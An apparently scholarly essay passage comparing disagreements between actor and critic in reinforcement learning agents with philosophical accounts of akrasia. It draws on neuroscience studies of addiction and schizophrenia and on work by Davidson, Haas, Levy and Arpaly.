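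The same fault could make a simple habit harder to reverse. Suppose a response earns 1, both step sizes are 0.1, and each error changes the actor's preference for the response directly. A working critic learns to predict the reward, so the error shrinks, and after 50 trials the preference has risen from 0 to about 1. With the damaged critic, every error is still 1 and the preference reaches 5. If the response then earns −1, the working critic's error starts near −2, because the rat expected a reward. The preference returns to 0 after 7 more responses with the working critic and after 50 with the damaged one.

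Takahashi and colleagues also consider whether the prediction error itself was damaged. That would explain why the ventral neurons stopped distinguishing the odours, but it would also leave the actor with no signal to learn from. Since the rats still learned the original task well, some other learning system would have to compensate. They point out that the odour task is a weak test of either explanation, because each trial requires only one action and the result follows immediately. A task with several actions before the reward should reveal larger deficits. Recordings of dopamine neurons should show whether the error is missing or consists mainly of immediate rewards.

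The reversal problem may also originate in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what cues predict. Takahashi and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which removing this region restored normal reversals in cocaine-treated rats. They accept this as evidence that abnormal activity there is the more immediate cause.

*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) presents a rival model that attributes compulsive drug use to a shift of valuation from the ventral to the dorsolateral striatum. It cites measurements of dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Drug-related cues soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, but only after extensive training in the dorsolateral striatum. A lesion of the ventral striatum prevented the later response from developing on the same side. This fits the idea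 that the ventral striatum influences the actor's learning signal. But a critic that valued every state equally would produce no error when a cue appeared, so these rats' critics cannot have failed completely, at least for drug cues.

### Preferences that keep their old context

Even when the actor and critic are undamaged, a person can choose an option with a lower expected reward than another available option. The actor learns from how an action compares with the critic's value for the situation, so its preferences depend on the alternatives available during training and can be misleading when those alternatives change.

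Suppose someone learns to choose between A and B, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and separately between C and D, which give the same reward with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. If the person chooses evenly within each pair at first, the average reward is 0.35 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second. The table shows the average error after each choice at that point. It also shows the actor's preferences after 40 choices per pair, assuming an always accurate critic, an actor step size of 0.5, and no chance variation.

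| Option | Chance of reward | Average error at first | Preference after 40 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.25 | 1.35 |
| B | 10% | −0.25 | −1.35 |
| C | 80% | +0.05 | 0.47 |
| D | 70% | −0.05 | −0.47 |

The actor favours the better option in both pairs. But if it chooses between A and D using the usual exponential formula, it picks A 86% of the time, although D is rewarded more often. It also picks A over C 71% of the time, which earns it 0.2 less reward per choice. Even after 1,000 choices per original pair, it would still pick A over C about 70% of the time. A learner that stored a separate value for each option would favour C.

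The critic has values for the two original pairs but none for A and C together. The actor chooses the option with the lower expected reward, but this doesn't contradict any of the critic's estimates, which matters when comparing the choice with weakness of will.

### People who choose the poorer option

Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, tested 21 people with these probabilities. Participants practised each pair 40 times and saw the outcomes of both options after every choice. Then, without warning, they had to choose between A and C. They completed eight blocks of this procedure, each with new symbols. On the first choice after the switch, they chose A, the poorer option, more often than expected by chance (p = 0.0035).

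Two earlier experiments, with 30 and 24 people, ruled out simple confusion about the new pairs. When two options had paid equally often, participants preferred the one whose old partner had been worse. When one option had paid 70% of the time and another 50%, but each had paid 20 percentage points more often than its old partner, participants chose between them at chance level. The actor in the example above would behave the same way, because its preferences depend on the margin over the old partner.

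Klein and colleagues nevertheless found that their own actor-critic model explained the choices after the switch poorly. A relative-value learner, which needs no actor that learns separately from a critic, explained them better. It stores one number for each pair, the expected difference in reward between the options, and updates it using both outcomes. A's advantage over B is 0.5, while C's advantage over D is only 0.1, so the model favours A when A and C are paired.

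In the first two experiments, the relative-value model gave participants' actual first choices an average probability of 0.62 and 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.42, worse than guessing, for a model that learned each option's value separately. However, each person made only four such choices. Klein and colleagues also argue that learning a policy directly cannot explain the results, because a new pair would require a new policy. That holds if the policy is specific to each pair, but an actor that learns a preference for each option can use those preferences in a new pair. The results therefore count against the actor-critic model that Klein and colleagues fitted, but other versions could still produce them.

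Brain scans from the second experiment give the relative-value account some further support. Activity in the striatum rose with the reward on the chosen option and fell with the reward on the other, as Li and Daw had found in a very similar task. It also fell when people expected a larger advantage for their choice, which fits a prediction error for relative value. Li and Daw found no effect of expectation, and Klein and colleagues suggest that different methods of analysis may explain the discrepancy. Klein and colleagues found no signal in the striatum that could update each option's value separately, although they note that scans could miss a brief one.

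Both models may also leave out part of the brain's response to sudden change. Li, McClure and colleagues (2006), in *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game*, found that a sudden change in rewards engaged areas of the prefrontal cortex, a response that a simple actor-critic model did not capture.

### Gains, avoided losses and schizophrenia

By the same reasoning, a person could learn to avoid losses and still not prefer an option that usually wins money to one that usually avoids losing it. Suppose that in one pair of options, the good one wins 5 cents 90% of the time and the other wins 5 cents 10% of the time. In a second pair, the good option loses 5 cents 10% of the time and the other loses 5 cents 90% of the time. The good options are worth +4.5 and −0.5 cents. If the person chooses both options in each pair equally often, the pairs are worth +2.5 and −2.5 cents, so each good option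 is 2 cents better than its pair's average. An actor would learn equal preferences for the two good options, while Q-learning would give the first a value 5 cents higher.

In 2012 James Gold and colleagues used a task of this kind to study schizophrenia. Participants learned two pairs that offered gains and two that threatened losses. According to *COMPASS*, which describes software for modelling psychiatric data, patients with prominent negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, learned poorly from gains but not from losses. Gold and colleagues fitted a model that combined an actor-critic with Q-learning. The parameter that balanced the two was lower in these patients, which indicated that they were less able to compare gains with avoided losses. Their choices therefore looked more like those of an actor guided by a critic of situations, with less influence from the value of each action.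 Gold's participants saw only the outcome of the option they chose, unlike those of Klein and colleagues, so people's choices can depart from expected value even when they don't see both outcomes.

Later findings are more consistent about the learning deficit than about its connection with symptoms. Waltz, Xu and colleagues, in *Motivational Deficits in Schizophrenia Are Associated With Reduced Differentiation*, compared 27 medicated patients with 27 controls and linked motivational deficits to a smaller difference between the striatum's responses to gains and to avoided losses. But Hartmann-Riemer, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2017), in *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy*, found that 64 patients had a learning deficit compared with 19 controls, and that the deficit was not related to how apathetic the patients were.

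The 2021 review *Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* similarly concludes that such models capture patients' overall behaviour but do not consistently relate it to negative symptoms. The 2026 review *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* still describes the problem as difficulty in forming, maintaining and using representations of value. It lists other possible causes of patients' reluctance to choose high-effort options, including overestimated effort, the effects of medication, and accurate values that fail to motivate behaviour. Only the last resembles an actor that does not follow an accurate critic. The balance between Q-learning and actor-critic learning in Gold and colleagues' model does not measure this kind of failure.

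## Philosophical arguments about acting against one's own evaluation

A disagreement between actor and critic resembles, at first sight, akrasia, or weakness of will. A person who values an outcome accurately but does nothing to obtain it comes close to akrasia. Philosophers define akrasia strictly, and some deny that it ever happens. The resemblance can be checked against each condition in their definitions.

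### Davidson's puzzle

The puzzling case of weakness of will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains, is a person who freely does one thing while believing that another would be better all things considered. Someone who chooses the less healthy of two desserts is not weak-willed in this sense if they think the tastier one is better overall. Plato's Socrates claimed that nobody ever freely does what they believe is worse overall.

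Most of the later debate responds to a paper that Donald Davidson published in 1970. He calls weak-willed action "incontinent". An agent acts incontinently in doing b if the agent does b intentionally, believes that an alternative a is open, and judges that, all things considered, a would be better than b. Davidson was certain that people act this way, but he also found two principles about action persuasive. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* presents the problem as three claims that seem inconsistent:

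- P1. Someone who wants to do a more than b, and believes that both are possible, will do a if they intentionally do either.
- P2. Someone who judges a to be better than b wants to do a more than b.
- P3. People sometimes act incontinently.

Suppose a lecturer judges that marking essays would be better than watching television. P2 implies that she wants to mark essays more than she wants to watch television, and P1 implies that she will mark them if she intentionally does either. She therefore cannot intentionally watch television instead, but P3 seems to require that people like her sometimes do.

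Davidson answers that "better, all things considered" and "better" express different judgements. The first is conditional. The lecturer judges that marking is better in light of all the reasons she has considered. She has not yet concluded outright that marking is better, just as a detective can see that all the evidence so far points to one suspect without concluding that he is guilty. P2 concerns only the outright judgement, so she can stop at the conditional one and watch television without breaking P1 or P2.

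In later work, Davidson identified intentions with outright judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* points out that this implies the lecturer concludes outright that television is better. She breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is to do what one judges best on all the available relevant reasons, but she does not contradict herself. She has a reason to watch television, since she enjoys it, but no reason to watch it rather than mark the essays.

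Many philosophers reject this answer, as Tenenbaum notes in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*. In Michael Bratman's counterexample, Sam is drinking wine although he needs a clear head the next morning. He says without qualification that it would be best to stop, but he keeps drinking. Davidson would have to treat Sam's judgement as merely conditional, but nothing in the story suggests that Sam still has doubts.

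### Evaluation and motivation in an artificial agent

P2 is a psychological claim when applied to people, but whether it is true of an artificial agent depends on the agent's design. If the critic's ranking stands for judgement and the tendency to act stands for wanting, P2 is true of any agent that always takes its critic's top-rated action. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people are like this. In his view, someone who says they ought to do something, and can do it but doesn't, does not really think they ought to.

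An actor-critic agent breaks P2 whenever its greedy gap is positive. A change in the critic's ranking affects the actor only through further training, and may never affect it if the actor is stuck. This looks more like Alfred Mele's account of people, in which a desire can have more motivational force than the person's evaluation of its object justifies. For example, an immediate reward may attract someone more strongly than they think it should.

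Hare would reply that if actions reveal what an agent values, the actor's choice expresses the agent's real evaluation. The critic's ranking is then more like a person's report of what other people think they should do. Anyone who compares the disagreement to akrasia therefore has to explain why the critic's output should count as the agent's own judgement.

Separating motivation from evaluation also creates problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If someone's motive conflicts completely with their evaluation, the resulting action may look compelled rather than free. And if evaluation has no special connection to action, choosing the worse option is no more puzzling than failing to pick up the roundest stone on a beach. A greedy gap by itself shows only a difference between two numbers.

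### A verdict at the time of acting

Davidson's definition requires a judgement that compares the available actions. A critic that estimates only the state value V does not compare actions. The same problem affects the people who chose the poorer option after experimenters rearranged the pairs. If their critics had values only for the original pairs, these people had no judgement about the new pair to act against.

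A Q critic ranks actions, but agents such as DDPG and TD3 use it only in training and need only the actor when they act. The gap between actor and critic at a particular moment may never be calculated unless an experimenter does so later. People also believe many things that they are not thinking about, so values stored in a critic's weights might still count as a judgement. That defence fails once developers discard the critic, as they usually do with language models.

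The judgement must also be current. Someone who acts against what they thought yesterday may just have changed their mind.

### The same agent

*Discovering Agents*, which uses causal diagrams to identify agents, models a simple actor-critic system as two agents. The actor's utility is the value the critic gives to its action, while the critic's utility depends on how well its values match the actual reward. On this model, a disagreement between them resembles a client ignoring an adviser, and neither shows weakness of will.

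Something can have separate parts with separate objectives and still be one agent. Barto's warning that the critic is inside the animal applies here, and human decisions may also come from competing systems. Julia Haas's *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* discusses a similar worry about Chandra Sripada's theory of willpower, which divides the mind into a deliberative and an emotional system. If one system restrains the other, only part of the person may seem to have acted. Sripada replies that nearly every action comes from some part of a person's psychology, and that an action belongs to the whole person when it reflects their overall evaluative commitments.

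This reply creates a problem for the actor-critic comparison. If the critic contains all of an agent's values, an action that the critic rates low does not reflect those values. The action belongs to the whole agent only if the actor's learned preferences are also among the agent's values, but then the critic does not contain all of them.

### All things considered

A critic's estimate is comprehensive in one respect, because it covers all expected future reward, however distant. It leaves out anything the designers care about but did not reward. This does not necessarily make the estimate incomplete from the agent's point of view, since a person's overall judgement also covers only what that person considers relevant.

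A more serious difficulty is that Q(s,a) assumes the agent follows its current policy after the action. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or move to a second room where one button gives 5 and the other gives nothing. If its policy presses the rewarding button only 10% of the time and γ = 0.9, moving has a Q of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the critic assigns a higher value to taking the immediate reward. An agent that takes it shows no gap between actor and critic in the first room, although moving and then pressing the rewarding button would be worth 4.5.

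A person in this position could reasonably judge both that the best course is to move and press the right button, and that it is better to stay if they expect to press the wrong one. Q expresses only the second judgement, which takes their future mistakes as given. An agent can therefore fall far short of the best plan available to it and still do what its critic rates highest at each step.

### A free and intentional act

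An akratic act is something the agent does for a reason, so a reflex or a malfunction does not count. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for, though both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs. If an actor only imitates recorded behaviour and a critic selects among its proposals, the actor alone would not be an agent on Butlin's view and so could not be akratic, though the combined system might be.

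Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of what can reasonably be called acting for reasons. The basic actor-critic loop has no such model, so even if it qualifies as a minimal agent, it is a weaker candidate for akrasia than an agent that plans. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the essential property of any agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. It is debatable whether a Q critic meets this standard, because it predicts how much reward an untried action would bring but not what would happen.

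To count as acting against one's own evaluation, an act must also be free. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that a reinforcement learning agent with accurate values, acting without error, can choose only what its reward function favours. It can do something else by accident, through ignorance or by mistake. Adding randomness to its choices would make them less predictable but would not give the agent control over them.

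If Sripada is right, acting against an accurate critic is always some kind of failure of competence. Such a failure could still be akrasia, because Davidson also considered akrasia a defect in the agent's reasoning. But anyone who compares actor-critic disagreement to akrasia then has to distinguish a weak-willed failure from an ordinary malfunction.

Neil Levy gives an example in the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, an online discussion among philosophers and psychologists. Nessa thinks she should work on a paper she has promised but watches Netflix instead. She would have worked if someone had paid her to write, or if there had been less to watch. Her behaviour responds to reasons even though it goes against her judgement.

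An experimenter could give the can-collecting robot a similar test by raising the reward for recharging, letting the critic learn the new values, and keeping the actor fixed. The actor would keep waiting, however large the reward. Training the actor further would eventually change its behaviour, so an ordinary actor responds to reasons over the course of learning but not at the moment of choice.

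### Three disagreements and one mistaken agreement

The last row of the table describes an agent that makes a mistake by following its critic. An outside observer might also call this weakness.

| Case | Verdict at the time of acting | Same agent | All things considered | Free and intentional act against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exploration | Yes, if the agent runs a Q critic | Yes | No, Q omits what the agent may learn | No, it serves a wider purpose or is random |
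| Actor stuck at a low-rated action | Only if the agent runs the critic | Arguably | Arguably | Against it, but probably not free |
| Worker using an old copy | Possibly, on another machine | Only if the whole system is one agent | Arguably | No, the worker lacks the verdict |
| Actor following an overestimating critic | Yes, but mistaken | Arguably | Arguably | No, the act agrees with the verdict |

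Exploration fails as an example of acting against one's own evaluation because the critic's ranking leaves out the value of information. Suppose the critic rates waiting at 10 and recharging at 9, but there is a 30% chance that recharging is actually better. If learning this would raise the value of a low battery by about 3.8, the chance to find out is worth roughly 1.1, more than the 1 point the agent appears to give up by recharging. An agent that recharged for this reason would be like a person who picks the less healthy dessert because it is better overall.

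Most exploration rules involve no such calculation. An ε-greedy agent occasionally picks an action at random. Its designer has a reason for the rule, but the agent has no reason of its own for taking that particular action, so the action is not intentional in the way akrasia requires.

The stuck actor comes closest to acting against one's own evaluation. The cart's actor keeps pushing gently to the left although its critic rates a hard push to the right higher. More training does not remove the disagreement, and the critic may be correct. The case also resembles that of Davidson's lecturer, because the gentle push brings some reward but nothing in the agent's values favours it over the hard push.

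The difficulty in this case is whether the agent acts freely. The cart is physically able to make the hard push, but the actor's output is fixed, and the critic's ranking cannot change it while the agent is acting. The actor produces the one action that its training left it with, whereas in the usual picture of compulsion a stronger desire overpowers the agent's judgement.

A worker using an old copy of the policy is like an employee following yesterday's instructions because today's have not arrived. The learner may already have a critic that rates the worker's action low, but the worker has no access to it. Some philosophers discuss weakness of will in groups, so it might be possible to treat the whole distributed system as one agent. Even then, the disagreement is most naturally described as a delay in communication. If the critic changed only after the worker acted, there was no conflicting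 rating at the time of the action.

When an actor follows a critic that overrates searching on a low battery, the robot makes a bad choice because its evaluation is false, not because its actor and critic disagree. This fits Socrates' view that people who choose the worse course do not believe at the time that another is better.

### Whether the critic speaks for the agent

In all four cases, the critic's estimates are treated as the agent's judgement. Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, similarly liken a person's values to a critic's learned estimates of future reward. On this view, a person who values freedom, for instance, has learned that freedom leads to rewarding things.

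The best argument for this view is that the critic influences behaviour in two ways. It trains the actor, so even habits that no longer involve any evaluation came from the critic. And when people think ahead, something has to evaluate the outcomes they imagine, which a critic could do. The critic would then control behaviour except when the actor generalises its training wrongly to new situations. On this view, a greedy gap is a failure to carry out the agent's values, which would help explain why it resembles weakness of will.

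Heroin is a difficult example for this view. If someone who had always avoided heroin took a dose, their reward system would respond strongly, but it seems wrong to say that they now prefer heroin. Their avoidance comes from what they have learned, and much of this learning may be stored in the actor. An observer who examined only the reward system would therefore miss part of what the person values.

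A supporter can answer that the critic currently gives taking heroin a low value. A person considering it also thinks about withdrawal and the damage to their life, which lower the expected value of the whole plan. The estimate would become high only after the experience had changed the critic. Before the dose, the actor and critic agree that heroin is a bad choice, so there is no greedy gap.

This answer shows that the example is not akrasia, because a judgement that someone would make after becoming addicted is not one they hold now. But it does not show that the critic and the person's values are the same. After addiction, the critic might rate the drug highest while the person still sincerely judged that they should stop. Acting in line with the critic could then be akratic.

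Philosophers also disagree about whether addiction is akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nick Heather's view that addiction is a special form of akrasia, in which people repeatedly act against both their present judgement and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden replies that addiction is unlike giving in to a temptation, because addicts may take drugs out of habit and without pleasure, and many try to stop with an effort that would succeed at most tasks.

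### Competing systems of evaluation

In the Brains Blog discussion, Haas argues that people have at least three systems for choosing actions, and she does not identify a person's judgement with any one critic. A hardwired system produces automatic approach and avoidance. A habitual system stores the values of actions learned from past experience, and a deliberative system works out the consequences of possible actions. The system with the highest expected accuracy takes control, even if another system assigns a higher value to a different action.

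Suppose the robot has both a habitual and a deliberative system, and people have just stopped bringing it cans. The habitual system still rates waiting at 10 and recharging at 9. The deliberative system accounts for the change and rates recharging at 11 and waiting at 9.9, since waiting would only postpone the recharge. After thousands of similar visits, the estimated error is 0.5 for the habitual system and 2 for the deliberative system. The habitual system takes control because its estimated error is lower, so the robot waits.

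Haas calls this "habitual weakness of will". If judgement belongs to the deliberative system, the agent can judge one action better and choose another, as Davidson did when he got up to brush his teeth even though he thought it would be better to stay comfortably in bed. Sebo (2014) gives a compatible account in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, arguing that people can hold two best judgements at once and act on the less comprehensive one. The robot's deliberative evaluation is more comprehensive because it includes the fact that people have stopped bringing cans.

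However, this explanation supports the actor-critic comparison less than it may appear to, because a disagreement between actor and critic is a conflict within Haas's habitual system. Both belong in that system because, in the basic loop, they learn from past experience without working out consequences. Sebo's account also does not help with a conflict between TD3's two critics, because both learn from the same data and neither is more comprehensive.

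Haas also describes a case in which deliberation stops too early. J. L. Austin imagined himself calmly taking a second portion of dessert at a formal dinner. According to Haas, the dessert's attraction may trigger the hardwired system, which removes the alternative from consideration before deliberation evaluates it. An artificial agent could fail similarly if its critic chose from a few sampled actions that did not include the best one. Its choice would then show a gap when compared with all possible actions, but not when compared with only the actions it considered.

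Agnes Moors, another contributor to the discussion, argues that the evidence for habits in people is weaker than Haas's account suggests. She cites a series of five failed attempts to find habit learning in humans. Researchers usually look for habits by making an outcome less valuable and checking whether people still pursue it. But people may still pursue it because it serves a different goal, as when someone who is full keeps eating to relieve stress. Moors explains weak-willed behaviour as a conflict between goals, in which the chosen action may have the higher expected value.

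In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas argues that once one of the systems competing to control a decision has won, the others stop evaluating it, and the agent does what the winner values most unless something interferes. On this view, people can resist very strong desires but not their strongest one. A desire that seems strongest before the competition may belong to a system that loses, and it is then no longer the strongest when the person acts.

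This creates a problem for her account of akrasia, which requires a conflict at the time of acting. If the deliberative system has stopped evaluating the options, its verdict may no longer be present. The two claims are consistent if the person can still remember or report the verdict after the system that produced it has lost control. An experimenter could check this directly in an artificial agent by recording whether the losing evaluation remains available to the rest of the system.

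### Changed minds and several kinds of lapse

Levy doubts that any single mechanism explains all the behaviour that people call weakness of will. In the Brains Blog discussion, he allows that people's desires may sometimes be stronger than their judgements warrant. In other cases, people may be wrong about what they judge best, because they infer their own judgements from what they are inclined to say. He had earlier defended the explanation that self-control gets depleted, but lost confidence in it after important experiments failed to replicate.

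Levy also describes judgement shift, in which a person changes their mind before acting. Someone may sincerely decide not to take a drug, then see a sign that it is available and conclude that today is an exception. He connects this with drugs' direct effect of raising dopamine. Normally the prediction error disappears once a person has learned to expect a reward, but a drug keeps producing an error. If every dose produced an error of at least 1 and the step size were 0.1, the drug's value would rise by at least 0.1 per dose, or at least 10 after a hundred doses.

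A person whose judgement has shifted acts in line with the new judgement, as the robot does when a few lucky searches raise its critic's estimate to 12. Levy acknowledges that extending this explanation from addiction to ordinary temptation is speculative.

A preference can reverse as a reward gets closer, even without new information. Nora Heinzelmann, in the same discussion, considers a person who resolves to skip dessert to sleep well but orders it when dinner arrives. A critic with a constant discount rate cannot reproduce this reversal. As both rewards get closer, their discounted values rise by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

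Different discount rates can produce the reversal. Suppose that, before discounting, a dessert at dinner is worth 6 and a good night's sleep five hours later is worth 15. For each hour of delay, the person multiplies the dessert's value by 0.7 and the sleep's by 0.8. Six hours before dinner, the dessert is worth 0.7 and the sleep 1.3, but at dinner the dessert is worth 6 and the sleep 4.9. Heinzelmann describes the dessert as the less steeply discounted reward, but with constant rates this reversal requires the dessert to be discounted more steeply. She points out that the model describes a changed preference and cannot represent someone who orders dessert while still preferring to skip it.

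If Levy is right, the question of whether actor-critic disagreement is akrasia may be too general. An actor that lags behind its critic could resemble a persistent habit, while a critic that overestimates value could resemble a change of mind, and evidence for one comparison would not support the other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Holton separates weakness of will from akrasia and defines it as giving up a resolution too readily, where the resolution was meant to resist the temptation that defeats it. This definition does not easily fit a lagging actor, which has roughly the opposite fault, since it keeps its old behaviour after the critic's evaluation has changed.

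### When the actor is right

Describing a greedy gap as weakness of will also suggests that the agent should have followed its critic. Nomy Arpaly argues that acting against one's best judgement can be more rational than following it. Her example is Emily, who has always thought she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless and unhappy, her talents lie elsewhere, and she has good reasons to leave, but she discounts them whenever she deliberates. If she leaves on impulse because of her feelings, she acts against her judgement but in line with most of what she believes and wants.

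Arpaly concludes that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief". In her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she adds that following a judgement can make someone seriously irrational when acting against it would make them only trivially so. Jonathan Bennett discusses a moral example, Huckleberry Finn. Huck's judgement that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, leaves out some of the most important reasons, but his affection for Jim stops him from acting on it.

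The robot's critic can be wrong in the same way. If the critic overrates searching, a robot that keeps waiting does better than it would by following the critic. But a good result is not enough to make the robot like Emily, whose feelings respond to real problems with her course. The actor might keep waiting because its earlier training included many failed searches that the critic no longer fits well, or only because it learns slowly.

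An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by retraining the same agent in an office where searching on a low battery yields a high reward. If the actor learned to search, its preference for waiting in the original office would depend on the results of searching in that office. If it waited in both offices, its choice to wait in the original one would have been right by luck.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is still faulty, since she acts without accepting the reasons that support her action. An agent's designer might raise a practical version of this objection. Suppose following the critic improves the return by 1 in nine out of ten disagreements and lowers it by 1.2 in the tenth. Always following it then gains 0.78 per disagreement on average. This is a reason to follow the critic as a general rule, but it depends on the critic's record. If the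 critic overrates unfamiliar actions, the reason no longer holds where the agent has little data.

Alison McIntyre makes a related argument about people who give in to temptation. Some admit that they are acting against their better judgement, while others persuade themselves that the judgement was wrong. McIntyre thinks that admitting the conflict is usually more rational. An agent with an accurate critic and a stuck actor has a similar advantage over one whose critic has come to overrate its actor's bad choices. The first agent's critic can still identify the better action, so a designer can use it to correct the agent.

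### The unfinished-learning objection

The simplest objection to comparing a greedy gap to weak will is that the gap is just unfinished learning. Training is supposed to make the actor favor the actions the critic rates highest, and until training is complete, the actor does not fully do so. This explains why a half-trained robot waits when it should recharge, without any appeal to weak will.

This describes actor lag well. In the two-action example with a perfect critic, more training closed the gap, and the agent's values didn't need to change.

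The objection is weaker for an actor at a local peak, which has finished learning in the sense that more updates don't change it. It also doesn't cover an actor that cannot represent the best policy. These failures may still be defects of training or design, but more training against the same critic would not correct them.

Whether a disagreement between actor and critic is akrasia does not depend on its cause, even when the cause is unfinished learning. Haas attributes the tooth-brushing in Davidson's example to a habit whose stored value has not adjusted to the circumstances. If unfinished learning meant that the robot was not akratic, the same would be true of the person in this example. Many bad habits presumably persist because people have not yet learned to act differently.

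The objection is stronger against the claim that the act is free. The lecturer could stop watching television now, but a robot with a fixed actor and no way to consult its critic can change only after its weights change. While it waits, it is not failing to use an ability it already has. Opponents of the comparison can therefore accept that the gap is real and lasting but deny that it shows a weak will.

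### What would make the comparison closer

An agent would be a better candidate for acting against its own evaluation if its critic ran while it acted and could affect its choice. Some methods already use the critic this way, either to shift the actor's output towards actions with higher Q-values or to select among the actor's proposals. But they apply the correction automatically, so the agent has no opportunity to notice a disagreement and fail to respond.

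The agent could instead receive the size of the gap as an input and decide whether to correct itself. Suppose that when its battery is low, the robot can give up 0.1 in reward to hand control to its critic for one step. Its critic rates recharging 1.25 higher than waiting, so handing over control would bring a net gain of 1.15. If the robot usually handed over control when it detected a gap this large but sometimes waited anyway, its behaviour would look more like Nessa's. It would look still more like hers if a larger reward for recharging made the lapses less common without further training.

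However, making the correction is itself an action. If the actor does not take it, the decision about whether to correct the original gap has its own gap of 1.15. This second gap could also come from lag or a stuck actor. Informing the agent of its disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee that any remaining disagreement is free or intentional.

People also prepare for lapses they expect. Mele describes a man who orders himself to get up from the television and paint the shed, because giving the order is easier than starting the work. Levy suggests avoiding places where temptation is likely. If an agent took precautions against its own predicted behaviour, that would be evidence that it represented its failures in some way.

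The robot could do this while its battery was still high. If it will search on a high battery and wait on a low one, a high battery is worth 12.5. A device that made it recharge on every low battery would raise this to about 15.4, so installing the device would be worthwhile if it reduced reward by less than about 2.9. The critic can represent this advantage because its values are already based on the robot otherwise continuing to wait on a low battery.

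However, buying the device would not prove that the agent represents a conflict between its actor and its critic's values, since an ordinary critic could simply learn that robots with the device collect more reward. A better test would offer the agent a similar device in unfamiliar situations, some where its actor followed the critic and some where it did not. If the agent bought the device mainly when it was about to act against its critic, it would probably be tracking the disagreement itself.
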